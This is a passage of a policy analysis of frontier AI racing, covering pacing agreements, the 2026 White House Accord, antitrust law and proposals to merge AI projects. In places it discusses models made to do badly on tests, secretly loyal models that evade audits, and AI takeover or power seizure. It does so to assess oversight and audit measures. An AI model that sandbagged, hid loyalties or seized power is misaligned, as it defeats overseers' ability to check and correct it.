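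The companies can tolerate longer delays when the hazard is higher. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 25% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can continue despite a delay of up to about eight months if the hazard is 11% a year, and about four years if it is 15%. Above 20%, pacing can continue despite any delay, although racing remains possible. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the hazard is just high enough for companies to want restraint.

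The model probably understates the problem, because in it a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is released. Real companies use unreleased AI models for their own research, and those models can do harm. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 95% of the agents ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

### One restrained company against a common rule

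The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and respond, but each laboratory in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* chooses its pace once and sticks to it. Gan used the paper's model to compare one laboratory's restraint with a rule that binds all three. Without any restraint, each laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

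| Share spent by the restrained laboratory | Share its two rivals choose | Catastrophe if one laboratory slows | Catastrophe if all three follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One laboratory that holds back alone achieves between 27% and 30% of what a common rule would, and its rivals slow down a little too. But their response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three laboratories holds back slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would keep without winning it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With five laboratories, the threshold rises from three times that amount to fifteen, so restraint in a larger field is more likely to make rivals speed up.

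In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three to slow down wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep such a promise because any company that cheats knows the others will find out and respond. The two models give different results for voluntary agreements mainly because their assumptions differ about what rivals can see and how they can react. Real AI companies can certainly react to their rivals, but they can't see much of what those rivals are doing.

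Gan found one other arrangement that slows laboratories to the same pace as a common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's AI equally, so each would take into account all the danger its own research added. Together, the laboratories would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, compared with 0.33% if speed didn't affect who won the prize but they kept their findings private.

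The result depends on laboratories publishing all their findings immediately. A laboratory that publishes after three months has a three-month head start, and one that keeps its best research private has a reason to rush that research. Gan's model also leaves out developers in other countries, who would read the findings too. Small teams could also use the findings to build dangerous systems of their own.

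Audits that don't limit speed reduce risk much less in Gan's model. As with larger safety budgets, laboratories would cancel part of the benefit by speeding up. For example, if audits made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the laboratories' old pace, but only to 66% after they sped up. The model doesn't measure whether auditors would catch particular faults.

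The laboratories in Gan's scenario can't change course when a rival does, and they don't consider what customers lose from slower progress or what the public loses in a catastrophe. The finding most likely to hold outside the scenario is that companies can accept rules about safety without accepting rules about speed, or the reverse.

### What the companies promised in 2026 and what they did

The first large public call for a joint slowdown in 2026 came from the AI companies' own staff. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that Fudenberg and Koh cite, employees of frontier AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. By September, 1,386 employees had signed it. They signed as individuals, so the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

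On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies would let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to do.
2. The leading companies would coordinate how fast they develop AI.
3. Governments would cooperate to extend the slowdown to the whole world.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver" from competition law so that companies could talk about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver to begin.

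The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The text fits on one page. The accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

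On 3 December officials met the companies to discuss how to carry out the Accord. The table lists the dates they set, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Subject | What companies promised | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI promised access like an employee's | OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors, but gave them less access than that |
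| Internal team and outside auditor | All six signatories of the Accord | Due by 31 December |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | All six | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Board committee to review compliance | All six | The companies aimed for a first meeting by 31 January 2027 |
| A common pace | Chief executives supported the idea in public | No published agreement set one, though Anthropic delayed its own next model |

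The companies acted fastest on promises that let them keep their place in the race. Letting in an evaluator takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, while a common pace would require the leader to give up part of its lead. Gan's reasoning therefore implies that the Accord will not slow anyone down. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a more hopeful reason to value the evaluators, which is that companies can't keep a common pace until they can see each other's progress.

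### How companies could check each other

An evaluator who only looks for unsafe models doesn't solve the problem of hidden progress. Rivals could respond in time only if evaluators told them something about what a company is building, which is the information companies guard most closely.

One solution would be for companies to agree on a limit and let evaluators inside each one announce only whether that company had complied. Rivals would learn about a breach within days but nothing about how the models work. The companies would still have to trust the evaluators, and small testing groups that depend on access to these companies might hesitate to announce that one of them had cheated.

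Deciding what to limit is also hard. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But as companies find better training methods, they can make faster progress with the same chips, so a limit on computing power restricts them less every year. A limit on capability addresses people's worries more directly, but evaluators can test a model only once it exists, and a company may be able to deliberately make it do badly on the tests.

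### More parties and developers outside the agreement

Fudenberg and Koh model only two companies, and agreements are more likely to break as the number of parties grows. If each company has a 5% chance of breaking an agreement in any year, independently of the others, an agreement between two companies has a 74% chance of lasting three years, while one among nine has a 25% chance.

Punishing a breach is also harder in a larger group. Two companies can hold each other to a deal by threatening to race if the other does. If one company out of nine cheats and the other eight start racing, they punish each other as well as the cheat and bring back the danger they wanted to avoid. If they keep to the deal, some of them may start cheating too. A government could fine the cheat and leave the agreement in place for everyone else.

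The Accord covers six American companies and none of the Chinese developers near the frontier. If the American companies agreed to halve their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, a lead of four to seven months would disappear in eight to fourteen months. Chinese developers would lead from then on, and the agreement would have delayed the frontier by four to seven months in total. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would slow down too.

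That time could be useful for safety research, but it is much shorter than the years of delay that a common rule produces in Gan's model. A longer slowdown would therefore require an agreement between governments. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and cite proposals in which each country keeps the other to a deal by threatening to sabotage its data centres. Such threats might discourage cheating, but if one country wrongly concluded that the other had cheated, a serious conflict could follow.

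### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint slowdown is risky because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

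US antitrust law makes it hard to defend an agreement between competitors on safety grounds. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that it had to forbid its members to compete on price, because cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978 and held that a group can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

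American law leaves room for other kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to joint research and setting standards. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice in advance how it would view a plan. A 2014 statement by the competition authorities said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or timing of releases.

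In autumn 2026 several current and former officials said AI companies needed no exemption from antitrust law. Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Evan Miller, a lawyer who wrote *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

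They are probably right about joint safety research and shared warnings. But according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies wanted an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the law is least clear on that kind of agreement. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such an agreement is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

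A court may have to rule on an alleged agreement among AI developers to slow down. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over it, saying it makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to a longer version of the Los Angeles Times article (Huamani, 2026), they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they do object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

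The suit relies heavily on the chief executives' public replies to Amodei. American courts usually require more evidence of an agreement than similar statements or behaviour. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model might therefore be lawful, since each company slows down only because it expects the other to respond. But companies that can't talk to each other will find it harder to agree on what counts as a breach.

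European law is worded more strictly but has a clearer route to an exception. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development, but it allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary, and substantial competition remains.

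Two European competition cases suggest how the law might treat such agreements between AI developers. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A minimum safety standard for AI resembles the washing-machine agreement, but an agreement that also stopped any company from being safer than the rest would resemble the carmakers' cartel. A limit on the speed of development falls between the two, and companies have to judge for themselves whether it meets the legal conditions.

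A law that limited every company's speed would avoid most of these problems, because a company that obeys a law isn't colluding with its rivals. American companies are also generally allowed to lobby together for such a law. But they would lose control over what it says, which might explain why some prefer an exemption.

### Whether agreements protect the companies already ahead

Critics think an antitrust exemption would mainly help the largest companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that asking for both regulation and an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the leading companies.

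A company in the lead could gain a great deal from a slowdown. It could spend less on research, sell its current models for longer and worry less about a newcomer overtaking it. In Gan's model, the common rule is the pace that maximizes the laboratories' joint profit, which is also how a cartel would choose its pace. The model leaves out customers, so it can't show whether they would be better off.

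An agreement to slow down that benefits incumbents can also benefit the public, since outsiders bear much of the harm when developers compromise safety to compete. A slower race could be worth higher prices and later products if the danger is real, but otherwise the companies would have permission to form a cartel with no public benefit in return.

The design of an agreement affects how much it protects the leaders. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, their order would stay the same. If the agreement instead limited the capabilities of the most advanced models, companies below the limit could develop as fast as they liked until they reached it. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing works this way, since the leader waits at the threshold while the follower races to catch up.

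Such a limit would protect the public without protecting any company's lead, but it would also bring more companies close together at the frontier, each with a reason to cheat. Companies could still compete on price, reliability and safety below the limit. A leading company that supported the limit would be offering to give up its lead, which would be good evidence that it wanted more than protection from competitors.

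## Merging the projects into one

Companies can break an agreement to slow down, and competition law may stop them from making one. A government could avoid both problems, at least within its own borders, through centralisation, which means replacing several projects with one. It could combine the companies or close all but the leader.

A state project might not have to buy any of the private AI developers. Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that the Defense Production Act lets the US president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. The project could use this law to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. People disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

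AI companies can come under public ownership without merging. If the state owned part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, they would still be two projects as long as each kept its own staff, computing power and decisions. SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reports that American officials were considering such stakes in leading AI companies in June 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, who warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the laboratories.

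### The case for one project

A project with no domestic rivals could use its country's whole lead to work on safety. In June 2026, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would have allowed a pause of only days or weeks, while a single American project could have used the country's whole four-to-seven-month lead over China.

A merger would also pool computing power. If three equally large companies merged, the new project would have three times as much as each had before. It wouldn't progress three times as fast, because progress also depends on ideas, but it could avoid doing much the same training run three times. If this lengthened the lead over China, the project would have more time for safety work later.

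One project needs only one set of rules about when to stop. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both allow for adjustments if a less careful competitor goes ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a key advantage of a government project is that it could set a single standard for pausing, without the concern that the least careful developer would benefit. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, accepts that having many developers may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

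A single project could also keep some technical variety. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each approach to alignment its own team, since nobody yet knows which will work. The Manhattan Project similarly assigned separate teams to different methods of producing fissile material.

### Racing at home and with China

In Forethought's paper on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other. A merger would also end any competition between companies on safety.

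A government could also reduce racing through regulation. A government strong enough to close every frontier company but one is presumably strong enough to limit how fast all of them develop AI. The fair comparison is therefore between a single project and several well-regulated ones. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that good regulation may be very unlikely in such a young field, in which case a merger would do more to reduce racing.

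Regulation works less well between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states can sometimes control a race to the bottom within their borders but struggle to do so outside them. It likens racing by several powers to "global Russian roulette". Merging American companies would not end the race with China, and could make it calmer or more intense.

The effect depends mainly on the size of the American lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a merger makes its progress 25% faster. If China's pace doesn't change, the lead grows to 12 months after two years, and the project could afford a long pause. But if China responds by speeding up just as much, the lead shrinks. China would still be behind by the same amount of progress, but it would now cover that distance in 4.8 months instead of six. (These numbers are invented.)

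Hadshar and Davidson think China would probably speed up, and that it might merge its own projects faster than the United States. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of advanced chips. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the American project.

A government that merges its companies in order to beat China will also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a long lead. This concern is realistic, because in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse reports. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that the argument for a national race assumes that some other country is racing or soon will be. Announcing a merger as a way to beat China could make that assumption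 true by prompting China to race.

### Security against theft

A stolen model can't be recalled, and a thief could remove its safeguards. Theft also reduces a country's real lead, because a rival that copies the best model catches up at once. A RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models.

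With several projects, a thief needs only one of them to have weak security. If three projects each had an independent 20% chance of having a frontier model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. A single project would be safer unless its own chance of theft were higher than that. It would have more money for security than any one company has now, and probably the government's best protection.

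However, spies would have more reason to attack a single project, and might start earlier, before its defences were ready. The project could also end up with more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. And a government could protect several companies without merging them. If official help cut each company's chance of theft from 20% to 5%, the chance that at least one lost a model would fall to 14%, so a single project would be safer only if its own chance of theft were below 14%.

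Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to stop criminals and smaller states from stealing models than to stop China. Less capable thieves would give up when security improved, but China has the resources to keep trying and the strongest motive.

### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any company has now, and fewer outsiders could restrain it. In the extreme case, a small group could use the project's AI to take permanent control of a country.

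One route to this is a secretly loyal AI model, which serves the interests of a particular person or group without its users or auditors knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models and that these loyalties can evade tests by outsiders. It is less clear how dangerous such models could be today. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to help the person it serves.

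Having rival developers is a good defence against secretly loyal AIs. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that someone who corrupts one company's model is unlikely to have corrupted all the others. A government that suspects a model could give the same work to models from several companies and have them check each other's answers. After a merger, it would have no independent model of similar ability to compare with the suspect one.

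Evidence that models from different companies share many errors weakens the case for several projects as protection against misalignment more than as protection against secret loyalties. Misalignment may come from training methods that every company uses. A secret loyalty has to be put there by somebody, so what matters is whether the same person could reach every company. If each of three companies had an independent 10% chance of being corrupted, the chance that all three were corrupted would be 0.1%, compared with 10% for a single project.

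But comparing models exposes a secret loyalty only if the loyalty affects the answers that people compare, and a model that waited for a rare opportunity to act could go undetected for years. The models must also be roughly equal in ability. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, in which case much of this protection would disappear even without a merger.

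A merger would also remove one commercial reason to sell the best models, which is that customers would otherwise go to a competitor. A single project could charge more, sell only weaker models, or keep the best for itself and the government. If AI became good enough to do most kinds of work, people without access to the best systems would have far less influence than those who controlled them. Companies with rivals also use models internally before releasing them, so competition shortens the time when only the developer has the best model but doesn't eliminate it.

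A merged project would probably also be closer to its government, because a president with limited time could follow one project much more closely than five. *Soft nationalization* expects the American government to gain more influence over the leading laboratories even without a merger, so merging may make less difference than it first appears. In October 2026 President Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". An Italian commentary, Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica*, says this concentrates decisions in the executive and excludes Congress, at least for now. The Force has not merged any companies, but it shows how an administration might run a single project.

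Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world:

1. The project decides whose instructions its AGI follows, and by default that authority stays with its own board.
2. The AGI quickly develops far more capable systems, which give the project a huge advantage over every other organisation.
3. The project uses this advantage to disarm or outmanoeuvre other states, and then chooses whether to give any power back.

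The note considers a private company the least likely to get this far, because its government starts with much more force and can monitor it or take it over. A state project has no such authority above it at home, although other countries could threaten it. Even so, the note prefers a government to lead the first AGI project, because a company's AGI might obey only its chief executive, and the government would probably seize the company in a hurry anyway. It proposes that several governments share control, so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

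### What could replace the check from rivals

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a single project from ignoring its legal limits once it had enormous power. Those limits would last only as long as the people in charge obeyed them. Competition restrains companies without relying on anyone's goodwill, because a company that treats its customers badly loses them.

Courts are probably the weakest substitute. They can act only when someone with a right to sue brings evidence, and a secret project would reveal very little. In *Conflict of Interest*, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe a dispute over the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court ruled that the White House had unconstitutionally coerced the companies. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without ruling on whether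 the pressure was lawful. Someone harmed by an AI model's hidden loyalty would find it even harder to show what had happened.

A legislature can do more, if it acts before the project becomes too powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal power over the project. The board would have to approve each stage of a model's development by a supermajority, after seeing evidence that it was safe to continue. Any member of the technical staff could pause a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Rivals have no comparable power to stop each other's training. But the board would depend on staff to report problems, and the American office that handles whistleblower cases says nobody has tested whether the law protects people who dissent through official channels.

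Audits are the best substitute for competitors finding faults in each other's models, and could work better. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hid a goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only auditors with access to the model's trained parameters and training data succeeded. A team that could only ask the model questions failed, and competitors normally have the same limited access. Better tools may help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including hidden loyalties, to test which tools find them.

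But auditors also have to want to find the fault. The government bodies now able to evaluate frontier models all belong to the executive branch, which has no incentive to check whether a model is loyal to the executive. Dillingham and colleagues therefore propose a technical team that answers to Congress. After a merger, however, that team would need capable AI to examine a very capable model, and only the project under investigation could supply it.

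Licensed resellers could replace some of the competition lost in a merger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. This would lower prices, widen access and expose the models to many more engineers. But every product would come from the same project, so a loyalty hidden in the original model could survive in all of them, and comparing the products might not reveal it. A reseller that needed the project's licence would also have a reason to stay quiet about faults.

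Strong audits and resellers together could therefore replace much of the scrutiny and access that rivals provide. But they would not give the public another frontier model to use if the project's model turned out to be untrustworthy.

### Forethought's conclusion and its critics

Hadshar and Davidson are uncertain, but their best guess is that centralisation would probably be bad overall, because they think it would greatly concentrate power and bring only doubtful benefits. They expect a merger to intensify the race with China, and they think regulation could control most of the harm from domestic racing.

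They also think the difference between good and bad versions of a single project matters more than the difference between one project and several. But a good version of either depends on the same government, and a government too incompetent to regulate five companies would probably run a single project badly too.

Hadshar and Davidson are not convinced that a merger will happen eventually, an expectation that leads some people to want to plan one now. Rising training costs should reduce the number of projects, but if revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, two developers could split the market equally and both make a profit. A government could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead, for example by making it sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one.

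Several readers of the paper thought it had overlooked how greatly a merger would slow progress. Running an AI project involves thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and research priorities, and a single project would probably make them less well than the best of several competitors. One reader compared AI to nuclear fusion, where many groups learned quickly in the 1960s until funders concentrated on one type of reactor and progress slowed. Another replied that fusion was hard and needed better magnets and materials, so the difficulty may have caused both the slowdown and the concentration.

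If a merger slowed progress, people who worry that AI is developing too fast might welcome it, but it would also reduce the American lead over China. A reorganisation that stopped work for half a year could eliminate that lead before the new project had trained any models.

Another reader objected to comparing one project with several at the same date. If pooled computing power brought AGI sooner, the single project would face its most dangerous decisions with less safety research to draw on. Comparing projects at the same level of capability is fairer, and makes a merger look worse if it speeds up AGI and better if it slows it down.

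Other critics think the conclusion depends on how likely misaligned AI is to take over. If an AI system seizes power, it no longer matters which people had too much power before. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than the estimates of many people who study it.

Whether a merger makes disaster less likely can depend on how high the risk of an AI takeover is to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger cuts the chance of a takeover by a quarter but doubles the chance of tyranny in a world without a takeover, from 5% to 10%. If the risk of takeover starts at 8%, the merger raises the chance of one disaster or the other from 12.6% to 15.4%. If it starts at 40%, the merger lowers that chance from 43% to 37%. Merging and staying separate are equally dangerous when the risk of takeover starts at about 18%.

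People who are much more worried about misalignment than Hadshar and Davidson are can therefore reasonably favour a merger. But they also have to believe that a merger would reduce the risk of takeover, and it might not if China sped up in response. The example treats tyranny and takeover as equally bad. Someone who thinks people could eventually recover from tyranny would favour a merger even if the risk of takeover were lower.

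The argument over "risky draws" suggests a middle position. The person who defended the paper's view there later became more worried about racing, and judged two projects probably better than one and also better than six. This matches the earlier table's results for 90% containment.

### Designs between one and many

A government that wants some of the benefits of a merger doesn't have to accept all of its dangers. The table compares three designs.

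| Design | Benefit of several projects that survives | Race that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One training project with many sellers | Wide access, low prices and safety tests for particular uses | With China, and among sellers to release products |
| International project | Independent governments that can block major decisions | With any capable country that stays outside, perhaps China |
| Public developer beside private ones | Separate models, methods and owners | At home and with China, though perhaps at a slower pace |

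In the design with many sellers, which came up in the discussion of Forethought's paper, a single project would do the pretraining and test the resulting model for catastrophic dangers. More than five companies would then adapt the model, build products and sell them. The law would forbid the project from doing anything else, so it couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or use its AI for political lobbying. No other Western company could increase the computing power used in pretraining, so that part of the race would end in the West.

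The main weakness of this design is that the project would still build AI agents for its own research. Those agents could be the most capable systems in the world, and the project could use them before any seller had access. A ban on selling products doesn't limit what the project's leaders could do with the agents in secret, so the design still needs independent auditors inside the project.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes dividing control of the project among governments. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban all other training of frontier AI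 models within their borders.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and which principles it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Requiring the founders' agreement is the stronger protection. Companies could buy shares but couldn't vote. If they bought all of the 23% on offer, and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. It would still need five of the eight other founders to agree.

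The proposal adds physical protections in case the United States ignored the rules. Half of the data centres would be in other member countries, and each founding country's leaders could shut the data centres down with a switch. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree to unlock them. The drawbacks are that one hostile or frightened government could halt the work and that more countries would have secrets to protect.

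This project could move quickly. The proposal is for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen, so that the project gets far enough ahead to pause when it needs to. AGI would arrive sooner, in exchange for more control over it. That trade is worthwhile only if the members use the lead to pause, because otherwise they will have brought the danger closer.

The race with China would depend on whether China accepted the terms. China could buy shares, and Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make China more likely to join. A non-member that agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the profits, cheap access to AI and promises to respect its sovereignty. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. That might persuade it to join, or convince it that it had to win the race.

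The proposal tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but leaves open whether it would be better than well-regulated companies. Forethought had earlier objected to a Western merger mainly because it would concentrate power. The international design reduces that concentration by giving several governments a say, but it would keep technical variety only if the members hired several companies to use different methods.

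A government could add a cautious public developer and leave the private companies in place. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a publicly funded project of this kind makes private rivals more careful, and UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Dziuda suggests that governments could also limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

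Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, suggest another way to get a public developer. A government that took over one failing company and left the others alone would have a laboratory near the frontier without adding a competitor. Taking over both OpenAI and Anthropic and combining them would be much closer to a merger.

A public developer would also provide an independent model to compare with the private ones. Comparing them could help expose a private model's loyalty to a chief executive or a public model's loyalty to a president. But the public model would have to stay near the frontier to be useful for this, which costs billions of dollars a year. A government paying that much might lose patience and order the laboratory to hurry, especially if China seemed about to take the lead.

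If a government ran its own laboratory alongside private companies, a later government could close it or change its orders, and the companies would still exist. After a full merger, a government that changed its mind would have to rebuild competing companies with staff and computing power that the single project controlled.
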